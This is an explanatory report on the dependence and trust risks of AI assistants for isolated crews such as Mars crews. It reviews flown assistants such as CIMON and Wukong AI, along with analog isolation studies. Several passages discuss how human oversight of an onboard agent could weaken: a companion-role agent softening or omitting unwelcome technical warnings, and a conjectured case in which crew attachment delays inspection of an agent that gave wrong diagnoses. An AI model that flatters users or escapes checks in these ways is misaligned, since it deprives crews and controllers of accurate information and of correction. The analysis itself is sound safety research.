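# Dependence and Trust Risks of AI Companions for Isolated Crews

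## Isolated crews, ground control and the two roles of an AI agent

An isolated crew is a small group of people who live and work for weeks or years in a place they cannot leave at will, with little outside contact. Examples include astronauts on long flights, people who winter at Antarctic stations, and volunteers who spend months in sealed test habitats. These crews rely on an outside team, called ground control (mission control in spaceflight), to plan, monitor and advise. Engineers are now building AI agents to take over some of that team's work and to keep crews company, and they may be tempted to give both jobs to one agent. The crew may then trust the agent more than it deserves, come to depend on it emotionally, disagree about whether it or a person decides, and gradually lose the ability to check what it does.

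A flight to Mars is the hardest case. The working assumption here is a crew of four to six people who will be away for about two and a half years. Lordos, Hoffman and de Weck (2024), in *Modeling Robust Mars Surface Architectures over a Broad Range of Mission Scales*, write that every NASA concept since the 1960s has assumed four to six people, but a NASA review of crew-size studies lists two from 1988 with crews of eight. Cannon and Sapp, in *Expertise and Training Considerations for Crew Complement to the Mars Vicinity*, report that there is still no accepted crew size. NASA's risk planners work with a mission length of 730 to 1,224 days, according to Antonsen, Connell and colleagues (2023) in *Updates to the NASA human system risk management process for space exploration*. *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* describes a NASA scenario in which four people are away for 850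 days and only two of them land, for 30 Martian days.

Radio signals between Earth and Mars travel at the speed of light, so the one-way delay is about three minutes at 56 million kilometres, the planets' closest recorded approach, and 22 minutes at nearly 400 million. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, use 22 minutes as the maximum, while Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Why Moon and Mars?*, give a range of 4 to 24. With a 22-minute delay, a crew member who asks a question waits 44 minutes for the answer, plus the time ground control needs to prepare it. If the one-way delay is *d* minutes and ground control needs *w* minutes to work the problem, its advice is based on data that are 2*d* + *w* minutes old when the crew hears it. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse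 Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, take *d* as 20 and *w* as 15, which makes 55 minutes; with a delay of 22 it is 59. The Sun also blocks the signal altogether for a period that Parisi and colleagues put at nearly two weeks and Cannon and Sapp at three.

### What ground control does today

Crews on the International Space Station get immediate help from a large ground team. A front room of 15 to 20 specialists watches the data, sends commands to the vehicle and talks the crew through its tasks. Including the experts in other rooms who support them, more than 80 people are available to deal with a fault during the day, according to Parisi and colleagues.

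In the paper that goes with the 2022 slides, Buckland and colleagues divide the response to a fault into detecting it, diagnosing it, choosing a remedy and carrying the remedy out. At present ground control leads every step. Astronauts on the station usually cannot see the measurements in which a fault first shows up, because nobody expects them to monitor that data. Controllers diagnose the fault by guessing at a cause and testing the guess, sometimes by adjusting the vehicle without the crew being aware of it. Engineers on the ground weigh the possible remedies, and if the repair needs a part, they can send it on the next cargo ship. When the crew does the work by hand, controllers often read out the steps, and the crew will stop partway and wait while the controllers confer.

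Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* describes how five thrusters failed one after another as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the space station in June 2024. Butch Wilmore took manual control after the first failure, and after the fourth he could no longer fully control the vehicle. Ground controllers analysed the failures as they happened, and test firings restored four of the five thrusters. With a communication delay of 22 minutes each way, the crew would have had to handle the failures without the controllers' help.

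Faults of this kind are fairly common. Buckland and colleagues estimate that the station has needed an average of 1.7 urgent diagnoses a year over its lifetime, and three to four a year while it was new. On 10 of Apollo's 11 crewed flights, the astronauts relied heavily on real-time help from ground control. A crew away for two and a half years would meet about four such faults at the station's lifetime rate, or seven to ten at the rate for a new vehicle. These estimates are crude because a Mars ship would be a different machine, but it would also be new, so the higher rate may be more relevant.

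So the work has to move on board, and Wu sets out the order in which it would move as the round-trip delay grows, using notional times. The crew takes over piloting first, at a delay of about three seconds. At five to ten seconds it has to carry out complicated tasks without real-time guidance, and at one to five minutes it makes urgent decisions by itself. From about ten minutes it manages the vehicle, which includes tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin. Crew autonomy, the extent to which the crew rather than ground control sets the crew's goals, plans and procedures, therefore rises with the delay.

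NASA treats the danger in this shift as one of about 30 human-system risks that a standing board reviews. Formerly called the risk of inadequate human-systems integration architecture, it now appears on NASA's website as the *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*. Under both names, the concern is that a crew with less help from the ground may be unable to deal with an unexpected critical malfunction or carry out a safety-critical procedure. The board scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5. In the scores that Buckland and colleagues presented in 2022, likelihood is 5 for every kind of mission, even a short one in low Earth orbit. Consequence rises from 2 in Earth orbit to 3 for the lunar surface and 5 for a Mars landing mission, because crews farther from Earth have less help when equipment fails. NASA last updated its page in September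 2025 without giving new scores, so the 2022 figures appear to be the latest public ones.

The board's colours, red for the Mars missions, are a guide to where to spend money and effort. They do not indicate whether a mission should fly, as Antonsen and colleagues explain. The board based the top score on past breakdown rates and on reconstructions of how long past repairs took, which analysts extrapolated to a Mars flight, rather than on observations of crews coping alone. Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021) conceded in *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* that nobody had systematically measured how performance changes when ground support shrinks. Experiments have not filled this gap. Four of the 22 papers that Parisi and colleagues reviewed tested problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, and all four used a delay of five minutes each way.

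AI comes in because four people would have to do the work of more than 80. Gore and colleagues (2021) thought AI could assist with faults but would not solve the problems itself. That judgement predates the current generation of AI agents, and by 2025 Wu was listing systems that can solve new, unanticipated problems as a challenge for engineers. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) wants onboard systems to automate as much as they safely can and ground control to keep whatever is not urgent. The tools Vera lists as still missing include a way for the crew to inhibit the automation.

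### Companion and operator

An AI agent that diagnoses faults, recommends actions or controls equipment is an operator. It needs accuracy above all, along with access to sensor data for diagnosis and to valves, pumps and heaters for control. Whether it is pleasant matters little. A companion is an agent that people use for conversation, company or emotional support. It needs personal memory, so that a crew member doesn't have to explain in month ten who her sister is, and it needs warmth, or at least a manner that people take for warmth. It can still be good company if it gets many facts wrong.

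A dual-role agent serves as both operator and companion. There is a reasonable case for building one, since spacecraft are short of mass, power and computing, and an agent that knows who slept badly could suggest that someone else do a delicate repair. But the two roles have conflicting needs. A good operator has to tell a tired crew member that they have misread a gauge, while a companion designed for comfort may soften the message or leave it out. The companion's memory also holds things said in confidence, while the operator's records should be open to anyone investigating a fault. Careful design can perhaps keep the roles separate inside one agent, but the crew would still hear both in the same voice.

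### Trust, reliance and four risks

Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust in automation defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adopts that definition for spacecraft. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on what the agent says or does. Trust tends to produce reliance, but people also rely on things they distrust. Hobbs and colleagues note that someone under a very heavy workload is likely to use an automated assistant anyway, and a crew of four doing the work of 80 will often be under that kind of workload.

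Over-trust means trusting an agent more than its reliability at a particular task warrants. An agent may be excellent at recalling a procedure but poor at diagnosing a coolant leak, so a level of trust that is sound for the first task would be excessive for the second.

When the agent gives advice, the crew can follow it or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
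|---|---|---|
| **Crew follows it** | Sound reliance: the crew gains from the help | Over-reliance: the crew acts on an error |
| **Crew rejects it** | Under-reliance: the crew loses good help | Sound rejection: the crew catches the error |

How often a crew follows advice is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges advice. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and the crew follows 90. The crew may have rejected the ten wrong ones, or it may have followed all ten wrong ones and rejected ten right ones. The rate is 90% in both cases, but only the second is a problem. There is also no general rule about whether following wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. Following a wrong instruction to open a valve can kill people, and so can dismissing a correct warning about a leak.

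Friendly conversation with a dual-role agent can also lead crew members to over-trust its technical advice. Research on trust between people, summarised by Hobbs and colleagues, separates belief in someone's ability from belief in their benevolence (that they are on one's side) and their integrity. Months of friendly talk may be evidence of benevolence, or at least the appearance of it, but not of ability with coolant loops. Yet a crew member may not keep the two beliefs separate when the same agent proposes a repair.

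The second risk is emotional dependence, which means needing the agent for comfort or company so much that its loss or alteration causes distress, or that the person neglects other support. Enjoying its company is not enough to count as dependence. The third is conflict over authority, where the agent, the commander and ground control give conflicting advice or orders and it is unclear who has the final say, or people refuse to accept who does. The fourth is the weakening of human oversight, which is people's practical ability to see what the agent does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. On a Mars flight, ground control can correct an action only if its consequences take longer than 2*d* + *w* to arrive, which is about an hour at the greatest distance. For anything faster, the crew are the only human check, and they may trust the agent too much or depend on it.

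These risks might reinforce one another. Suppose a crew member talks with the agent every evening for a year and comes to need it. When it attributes a temperature alarm to a failing pump, he accepts the diagnosis without checking the sensor data. The commander disagrees, and an hour later so does ground control, working from readings that are by then out of date. Some of the crew side with the agent and afterwards report less to Earth, a tendency known as detachment that can also occur in crews without an AI. Switching the agent off for an inspection would now deprive someone of their closest companion, so the inspection is delayed and the next wrong diagnosis is more likely to go uncaught.

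That is a conjecture, and any step in it could be wrong. People can be fond of a colleague and still check their work. Some evidence also points the other way. People often start by assuming that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly once it errs. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected that a single mistake would make pilots switch a system off. A Mars crew might similarly end up ignoring a useful operator. Much of the conjecture depends on whether affection for a companion would protect trust in the operator after such a mistake.

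### How other isolated crews differ from a Mars crew

Researchers have learned about isolated crews mainly from spacecraft, sealed habitats and Antarctic stations. Crews on the space station experience real danger and weightlessness, but they are close to home. On 8 January 2026, NASA announced that it would bring four astronauts back about a month early because of a medical concern, the first time it had made such a decision (KEDT, 2026). They were on Earth a week later. Vera estimates that a crew more than three or four weeks into a trip to Mars would need about a year to get back. Station crews can also talk to ground control and their families without noticeable delay.

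Researchers can impose the delay in sealed habitats on Earth, where they run simulated space missions called analog missions. Parisi and colleagues counted 92 of them. In Mars-500, one of the best known, which began in 2010, the delay varied from 8 to 736 seconds (just over 12 minutes). A wrong decision about the simulated ship could embarrass the volunteers, but it could not leave them without air, and they knew that help was just outside the door.

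Antarctic stations in winter come closer in that respect. The cold outside is dangerous, the heating has to work, and aircraft may be unable to land at the most remote stations for months. But the crews breathe ordinary air under ordinary gravity, and when the satellite link is up they can ask someone at home a question and get an immediate reply.

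## AI assistants flown or being built for astronauts

Astronauts have had AI assistants in orbit since 2018, and NASA is testing others on the ground. Most answer questions and leave running the spacecraft to people and conventional software. An assistant that depends on a computer on Earth would be nearly useless at Mars, but one that runs on board is harder for ground control to monitor.

### CIMON on the International Space Station

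CIMON, the Crew Interactive Mobile Companion, is a floating ball 32 centimetres across with a simple face on its screen. Airbus built it for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and IBM's Watson software handles speech and language. Astronauts can ask it aloud for repair manuals and experiment procedures, which keeps their hands free, and use it as a mobile camera, according to DLR's *CIMON*.

Airbus's website describes CIMON as "meant to both interact socially and assist during complex procedures", and lists ways of countering stress and "group think" among the functions still in development. Till Eisenberg, Airbus's project lead, thought emotionally intelligent assistants could be important to the success of long missions, according to eoPortal's *ISS*, a compilation of statements from the project's partners. Judith-Irina Buchheim, a medical researcher in Munich, expected CIMON to reduce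 stress by taking on some of the crew's workload. The developers were therefore aiming for something close to a dual-role agent, although on the technical side they mostly wanted it to explain and advise.

CIMON's first session took place on 15 November 2018, more than four months after it reached the station, and lasted 90 minutes. The engineers had trained the software on the voice and photographs of Alexander Gerst, a German astronaut, who also helped choose CIMON's face and voice. Operators on Earth steered CIMON at first, but it then turned and moved by itself, found Gerst's face, displayed the instructions for a crystal experiment, played a song and filmed him. Gerst and CIMON were meant to do three experiments together, one of them with a Rubik's cube, but eoPortal's chronology records only this session before CIMON returned to Earth in August 2019.

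Accounts of the session differ. Gwendolyne Pascua, who guided Gerst through it from a support centre in Lucerne, said the voice communication "worked perfectly". Airbus's announcement, in 50skyshades' *CREW ASSISTANT CIMON SUCCESSFULLY COMPLETES FIRST TASKS IN SPACE*, said CIMON passed "with flying colours". The Verge Today's *The debut of a new ISS AI robot ‘crew member’ went exactly* (2018) was less flattering. It opened with the line in which the computer HAL refuses an astronaut's order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and likened the European Space Agency's video of an early exchange to science fiction. A stilted first conversation is weak evidence of how a crew would take to CIMON over months, but an assistant can meet its engineers' criteria and still be awkward company. According to Digital Trends' *Video shows ‘Alexa in space’ aboard the International Space Station*, the aim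 of sending CIMON was to find out whether it could improve efficiency and morale, and 90 minutes with one astronaut could hardly settle either question.

CIMON could move itself and operate its own cameras and screen. Its developers describe no connection to the station's air supply, power or other vital systems. The language software ran in a data centre in Frankfurt, so each question went by satellite to NASA, then to DLR's control centre in Germany, Lucerne and Frankfurt before an answer came back. Eisenberg writes in IBM's *CIMON, the AI-powered robot, launches a new era in space travel* that engineers cut the wait from 8–10 seconds to one or two. For deep space, he proposes a server on board. That would solve the delay problem, but the questions and answers would no longer have to pass through computers on Earth, where people could inspect them as they came in.

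Airbus and its partners launched a successor, CIMON-2, in December 2019, with better microphones, a sturdier computer and new conversation software. Luca Parmitano carried out the first tests, and the developers expected it to stay on the station for up to three years, according to Airbus' *CIMON-2 Makes Its Successful Debut on the ISS* (2020). CIMON-2 has a switch that cuts the data from all its cameras and microphones. Buchheim stressed that the astronaut controls CIMON at all times, though her colleagues in Munich still had to work out what it should be allowed to do, know and say. SciTechDaily reports that NASA astronauts Mike Barratt and Jeanette Epps tested CIMON again during Expedition 71.

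Emotional support from AI assistants is still only planned. *Off-World Mental Health*, a scholarly article on technology for astronauts' well-being, describes CIMON as helping with work tasks and treats emotional intelligence as a future aim. It also describes a project by the company Ejenta to develop a conversational AI that would give crews emotional support on long missions. Such an AI would be a full companion, but the article describes these projects as in their infancy.

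Axiom Space's *CIMON* lists the work on the station as a pilot study, with an accompanying publication. One aim is to learn how to build robots that are "easy for humans to use and rely on". This is sensible for a device that displays procedures, but a Mars crew would also need to recognise when not to rely on it.

### Language models on Tiangong and the ISS

China's Tiangong station received an assistant called Wukong AI on 15 July 2025. Its developers adapted a Chinese open-source language model and gave it a knowledge base of spaceflight standards, according to Xinhua's *Tiangong space station taikonauts gain AI support* (2025). One model runs on the ground and provides in-depth analysis. A second runs in orbit, where the China Astronaut Research and Training Center says it handles critical and complex problems. On a flight to Mars, only an onboard model could answer quickly, because of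 the communication delay with Earth.

The crew used Wukong AI to prepare for a spacewalk on 15 August. The day before, Chen Dong and Wang Jie asked it for the work schedule, and it replied with links and guidance that Wang called "highly comprehensive". During the spacewalk, which lasted about six and a half hours, the crew had help from the station's robotic arm and the ground control team. Wukong AI's reported contribution was therefore to planning, and people on the ground were available to correct a mistake.

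Wukong AI's role in psychological support is less clear. Zou Pengfei, who works at the training centre, told Xinhua that the system provides information for complex operations and fault handling, and that this improves efficiency, "in-orbit psychological support" and coordination with the ground. That could mean that astronauts talk to Wukong AI about their troubles, or only that it helps specialists on Earth look after them. A friendly cartoon Monkey King in a spacesuit gives the greeting on its screen, but that is not evidence of a companion role. Zou's evaluation was that the system had run stably for a month and that the crew's feedback was positive.

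Space Llama, on the International Space Station, is a more limited tool. Meta and the US contractor Booz Allen developed it from Meta's Llama 3.2 model to help astronauts find documents, replace paper manuals and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Mousist (2025) notes in *ASTREA* that it was meant for the crew to use, not for autonomous control of the mission. The astronaut who asks a question has to judge the answer and take any action that follows.

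Mousist's own system, ASTREA, had more control over equipment. It ran on a computer mounted outside the station, where an AI controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) adjusted 15 of the computer's 16 processor cores to prevent overheating. A small language model processed summaries of the controller's recent performance and recommended how much it should experiment with new settings. Because the model sometimes took ten minutes to respond in early trials, Mousist did not use it for moment-to-moment control. In orbit, its recommendations at first came too slowly for the station's 90-minute cycle of sunlight and shade. After Mousist matched the timing to the orbit, the computer exceeded its temperature limit less often than with the controller alone. An AI agent has therefore influenced working equipment in space, although that equipment was the computer it ran on and no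 astronaut talked to the agent for company.

In another test, researchers used AI to plan routes for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the station (Stanford University, 2025). The astronauts prepared the area and stepped aside. For four hours, a researcher sent instructions to NASA operators in California, who relayed the commands to the robot. At Mars, the operators would be too far away to intervene this way.

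### Medical assistants in testing

NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA) helps a crew diagnose and treat illness when no doctor on Earth can answer in time. Google Public Sector's *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* describes it as support for a designated crew medical officer or flight surgeon, who makes the decisions. The 2025 prototype ran on Google's cloud, and NASA owned the source code, according to Jacobs's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*.

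A crew that has lost contact with Earth cannot use a cloud service, so NASA's Johnson Space Center has been working with the software company Red Hat on an offline version of a medical AI assistant. Tarre (2026), in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, reports that it handles text and images on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the space station. The engineers package each model with the software it needs so they can later establish exactly what was running. This would help someone investigate a bad recommendation, but it would not help a medical officer spot one at the time. As of June 2026, the assistant was still in testing, and the team had not yet demonstrated it to NASA's leadership.

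The developers tested the earlier version with a method that medical schools use to grade students' clinical skills. Google Public Sector says only that the results showed promise for reliable diagnoses. The website Puppetry gives figures for three simulated cases: 88% accuracy for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. If these are rates of correct diagnosis, the assistant was wrong about one time in four on flank pain. The offline version may do better or worse. The figures also do not show whether a medical officer would catch the errors. On some missions that officer may not be a doctor, and could be less skilled at diagnosis than the assistant they are responsible for checking.

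In autumn 2026 NASA and Google extended the project to a robot. Dille's *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept for medical needs and routine tasks. It would spend most of its time moving equipment, organising tools and handling supplies. If an astronaut had severe back pain that might come from kidney stones, the robot could fetch and prepare the ultrasound equipment, according to ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026). The crew medical officer would interpret the images and choose the treatment.

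The engineers have tried about 15 compact computers to find one that can run the robot without a link to Earth. They also plan to let astronauts direct it by voice, for instance to measure vital signs or do a simple ultrasound scan under the medical officer's supervision. These details come from 24 Канал's *NASA привлекает Google к разработке нового робота, который будет помогать астронавтам* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions*, calls the robot "dual-purpose", but both purposes are practical and neither makes it a companion.

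The officer and robot have separate roles on paper, and the officer would still make the decision, but perhaps not independently. CMO-DA might suggest kidney stones and the robot might bring the ultrasound scanner, so the officer would begin the examination with that diagnosis already in mind. CMO-DA also reportedly scored lowest on the case of flank pain, which kidney stones can cause.

### How close any of them comes to both roles

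| System | Role | What it can act on | Where the AI runs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMON and CIMON-2 | Help with procedures; social support planned | Its own movement, cameras and screen | Cloud on Earth in 2018 | Astronaut, with a ground team |
| Wukong AI | Technical advice; some link to psychological support | No equipment reported | Tiangong and the ground | Crew and ground control |
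| Space Llama | Documents and technical help | No autonomous control | Space station | Astronaut using it |
| CMO-DA | Medical advice | Nothing directly | Local computer, in ground tests | Crew medical officer |
| Google and NASA robot | Moving supplies, preparing medical equipment | Objects it can handle | Local computer planned | Crew medical officer |

No flown system is publicly known to combine emotional support with direct control of vital equipment. CIMON's developers wanted it to be good company, but it controlled only itself. Wukong AI comes closest in its stated purposes, since Zou mentioned both fault handling and psychological support, but the only help Xinhua describes is providing information. The public account of Wukong AI is short, so the system may have functions that the Chinese space programme has not announced.

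A dual-role agent could also develop gradually. Zou said engineers can quickly expand Wukong AI to handle mission planning and forecasting, and CIMON's makers always intended to improve its understanding of emotion. Neither change would look like a decision to combine the two roles. Researchers have also tried other assistants, including COSMIC, Harmony and Daphne-AT, with simulated crews on Earth.

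Astronauts have used AI assistants in orbit to display procedures, take pictures and prepare for a spacewalk, but this experience offers little evidence about emotional dependence. Gerst's session with CIMON lasted an hour and a half, whereas talking to a companion for half an hour every evening of an 850-day flight would add up to 425 hours. Gerst also left the station well before CIMON was returned to Earth, so his stay could not show how an astronaut would react to losing the assistant during a mission.

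Over-trust would be easier to detect, at least in principle. Researchers would need to know when the assistant was wrong and whether the crew followed it anyway. The published accounts from orbit don't include this information, and Wang's praise for a comprehensive answer doesn't show that the answer was correct. Even with such a record, station crews' habits might not carry over to a Mars crew, because station crews can quickly get a second opinion from ground control.

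## Isolation studies: how crews bond and drift from ground control

Understanding how an AI agent affects an isolated crew requires knowing how such crews behave without one. Most of the evidence comes from analog missions, where crews tend to contact ground control less as the months go by. Their moods and relationships with one another are harder to predict.

### Mars-500

On 3 June 2010, six men moved into a 550-cubic-metre set of sealed chambers at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow and stayed for 520 days. Russia had selected three, the European Space Agency two and China one. They did maintenance, experiments and emergency drills, and about halfway through, three of them walked on a mock Martian surface. Messages arrived with a delay from day 54 to day 470.

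*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes how the crew grew detached from ground control. The men told controllers less about their needs and problems and made more decisions themselves. They had found they could solve problems without breaking the mission's rules, so they had less reason to ask. That was sensible, but the controllers sometimes knew too little about the situation on board to make good decisions or give practical advice.

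Slow replies also led to mistrust. At the greatest simulated distance, a crew member who wanted confirmation had to wait at least 25 minutes for it. In the meantime, the crew and ground control each acted on guesses about what the other thought. Both became less satisfied with the exchange and trusted it less, especially during and after a simulated total loss of communication. This account is an interpretation of one crew's messages, though, and no second crew spent 520 days in the chambers without a delay, so boredom and fatigue may have caused some of the drift.

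The crew's own reports also suggest friction with the ground. For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) asked each of the six men every week whether he had had a conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. In 444 questionnaires, the men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another. Two men reported 85% of all the conflicts.

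The other four may have had more conflicts than they reported. The man who reported half of the conflicts had scored lowest, before the mission, on a test of people's tendency to present themselves favourably, so his crewmates may have been less frank. But the man who reported another third had one of the two highest scores on the same test. Crew members may also have found it easier to report a quarrel with someone outside the chambers than with a crewmate they had to keep living with.

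The men reported 23 conflicts with mission control before the simulated landing period, six during the 30 days around the landing, and 12 afterwards. The monthly rate was highest around the landing. The later decline may not mean that relations improved, because the crew was also telling ground control less by then, which would have left fewer occasions to argue.

Some crew members also had less company than others. After the mission, Basner and colleagues asked each man to name the two crewmates he had talked with most. Two men received most of the nominations, and they were also the only two to get through the mission without disturbed behaviour or signs of distress. Another man received no nominations, and the crew's worst sleeper, who also had the highest stress ratings, received only one. Two men kept such unusual hours that for a fifth of the mission they were asleep while the rest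 were awake, or the reverse.

### SIRIUS-19

The institute later used the same chambers for SIRIUS, a series of simulated flights to the Moon. The 2017 mission lasted 17 days, which was too short to show a trend. SIRIUS-19 ran for 120 days from March to July 2019 with three Russian women, one Russian man and two American men. From day 11 to day 108, every message took five minutes to arrive. A real signal to the Moon takes little more than a second, but the longer delay allowed a comparison with Mars-500.

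In the first ten days, when there was no delay, the crew and ground control had 320 phone calls lasting 11 hours in total. When the phone came back for the last ten days, they had 34 calls lasting one hour and 17 minutes in total. The average call was slightly over two minutes long in both periods, so the total time fell because they made 89% fewer calls.

Neither period had a delay, so the delay cannot have reduced the calls directly. The crew could have resumed phoning but mostly didn't. They may have formed new habits during the 98 delayed days, or, like any crew, they may have had far fewer questions after four months than in their first ten days in a strange habitat. Without a comparison crew that had a phone throughout, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop.

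The crew's video messages declined more gradually, from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end. These totals include the planning reports that each member recorded every morning and evening, which would account for 84 videos a week if nobody missed one. The other videos, which better indicate how much the crew wanted to talk, would then have fallen by about 70%, from 116 to between 31 and 36 a week.

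Ground control sent the crew 1,035 written messages, most of them containing formal instructions, and received 145. In interviews, the crew said they preferred video because it took less time than writing and felt less formal.

Supolkina and colleagues also coded what the crew said and found that statements about problems, requests and shortage of time all became less frequent. Contact picked up only in weeks nine and ten, when four of the six crew members made a six-day simulated landing. The Mars-500 crew had also contacted the ground more around its landing. Detachment can therefore reverse, at least for a while, when the crew needs help with an important task.

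There are two ways to read the decline. The favourable reading is that the crew was adapting well. People who have just lost most of their usual company and stimulation may want to talk to anyone outside, and that need fades as they settle in. Crews also learn to run the equipment, and this habitat needed less upkeep than a real space station, so its crew had fewer reasons to consult an engineer.

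The unfavourable interpretation is that the crew was withdrawing, since they shared fewer of their problems and needs in the second half and showed little goodwill towards the controllers. Supolkina and colleagues suggest the crew may have had "asthenization", a Russian space medicine term for mental exhaustion after long strain.

Both readings predict fewer messages, so message counts can't show which is right. An independent record of the crew's problems would help. The drop in messages was harmless if the problems declined as fast as the reports of them. Otherwise, ground control was becoming less aware of the crew's problems. Both readings may also be true, as they seem to have been in Mars-500, where men who had become good at managing alone left the controllers with too little information.

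In SIRIUS-19, the crew members with medium anxiety made no requests and proposed no initiatives in the messages that researchers coded, while those with low anxiety did both. The more anxious members still shared information more than twice as often as the others. Six people are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to take a lack of requests as a sign that a crew is doing well.

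Relations within the crew also changed. The researchers asked members whom they preferred as partners for work and for leisure, and used the answers to calculate an index of cohesion, which is how strongly crew members are bound to one another and to their shared task.

| Day of isolation | 18 | 36 | 76 | 91 | 103 | 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work cohesion** | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
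| **Leisure cohesion** | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Supolkina and colleagues summarise this as an increase in cohesion, but only the first row shows one. The changes are also smaller than they look. All the values are close to multiples of one ninth, and six people who each name three partners can form at most nine mutual pairs. If the index is the share of those possible pairs that formed, work cohesion rose by one pair and leisure cohesion fell by two.

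Leisure cohesion fell between day 36 and day 76, a period that included the landing. Splitting the crew into four who landed and two who stayed behind may have caused the drop. In the last month, some members began to look isolated from the group. Yet over the same mission, crew members came to describe one another as more like themselves. These findings are compatible, since people can respect a colleague's work without wanting to spend their free time together.

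### Giving the crew more control

If crews drift towards independence anyway, ground control could deliberately grant it. *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) studied six men in the Moscow chambers and 18 people who monitored them from outside. For the first ten weeks, mission control wrote the crew's schedule and talked to them without delay. For the last five weeks, the crew planned its own work, and messages were delayed as they would be on a flight to Mars.

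The crew liked the change. On average, they reported better moods and more self-direction. They met the mission's goals, and the researchers saw no adverse effects. The people outside reported more anxiety and confusion about what their jobs were. Within the crew, the four Russians rated their performance higher on all four measures during the autonomous weeks, while the two Europeans rated theirs lower and reported a larger rise in low mood.

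It is hard to tell whether autonomy caused the crew's better moods, because autonomy, the communication delay and the prospect of going home all came in the same five weeks. A second crew that went through the two phases in reverse order would have helped.

An earlier set of pilot studies, *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy in Space Simulation Environments*, gave similar preliminary results. Crews again welcomed autonomy, their leaders became more involved, and mission control became less involved. Cohesion rose under high autonomy at one site, the Haughton-Mars Project in the Canadian Arctic.

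In these studies, autonomy mostly meant control of the schedule. NASA researchers use a broader scheme with five dimensions, which Palinkas, Chou and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, list as mission objectives, flight rules, plan, procedure and command. On the first of these, low autonomy means that ground control sets the objectives and the crew has no say, and high autonomy means the opposite. A crew can be free in one dimension and tightly bound in another. It might rearrange its week as it likes, for example, but have no power to relax a safety rule. (Disputes over command raise separate problems, which accidents on Earth illustrate better than simulations do.)

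NASA tried the scheme on NEEMO 14, a mission to the undersea habitat Aquarius. According to the slides in *Examination of Communication Delays on Team Performance* (Leveton, Keeton and colleagues, 2012), the crew did one novel and one familiar task under low autonomy, on days 4 and 6, and another of each under high autonomy, on days 10 and 11. Cohesion, performance and teamwork were better under high autonomy. But the gain in cohesion was less than half a point, since the chart's axis runs only from 4.45 to 4.95. The autonomous phase also came second again, so the crew's extra practice at working together could explain some of the improvement. Leveton and colleagues wanted to repeat the study with more people.

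A later undersea mission, NEEMO 16, tested communication delay more directly. The crew handled unfamiliar emergencies with one-way delays of zero, five and ten minutes. Palinkas and colleagues report that five minutes already felt like having no contact at all. One comment read, "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own." In a simulated lionfish sting, the delay between the crew and the flight surgeon put the patient's safety at risk. Ground control kept responding to what the crew had been doing several minutes earlier.

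Most of this research is about crews, but Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance, Workload*, studied the controllers. During a 21-day analog mission, the controllers worked through routine and emergency tasks with the crew, sometimes in real time and sometimes with a 20-minute one-way delay. They completed all the real-time tasks, but 16.7% of the tasks with the delay remained incomplete.

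A third of the emergencies remained incomplete, against 12.5% of routine tasks. If those figures refer to the delayed tasks, the smallest whole numbers that fit are five incomplete tasks out of 30: three of 24 routine tasks and two of six emergencies. One different emergency outcome would then change the emergency rate by 17 percentage points. The controllers also made errors on six record forms under delay and on one in real time.

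Workload ratings rose with the delay, from 34.0 to 38.6 for routine tasks and from 52.8 to 58.7 for emergencies, but stress did not change significantly. Diamond's master's thesis, *Will Communication Delays Impact Mission Controllers?* (2022), appears to draw on the same research and covers two 21-day missions with delays of 10 and 20 minutes. Diamond also found that controllers completed fewer tasks under delay, but found no evidence that mood or workload suffered. The fall in completed tasks is therefore a more dependable result than the rise in workload, although it comes from very few tasks.

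Controllers felt more stress during emergencies than during routine work, but the crew failed to notice. Crews and controllers could easily misjudge each other this way when they cannot hear each other's tone of voice in real time. In Moscow, too, the outside monitors, rather than the crew, grew anxious when the crew gained autonomy. Some of the strain of crew independence seems to fall on the ground staff who monitor the crew.

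### Support between crewmates

Astronauts on the space station can call home. According to Leveton and colleagues, each person spent 15 to 20 hours a month on calls in 2001, when an internet phone had just come into use. A crew near Mars would not be able to make live calls, so its members would have to rely more on one another.

*Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) followed 64 people in analog missions. Fifty-two spent 45 days in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston, and 12 took part in SIRIUS-19 or the 240-day SIRIUS-21. Every few weeks they rated how often they received six kinds of support, such as advice, affection and someone to listen. Most gave separate ratings for four sources: crewmates, family and friends, the organisation running the mission, and the public. Total scores could range from 6 to 42.

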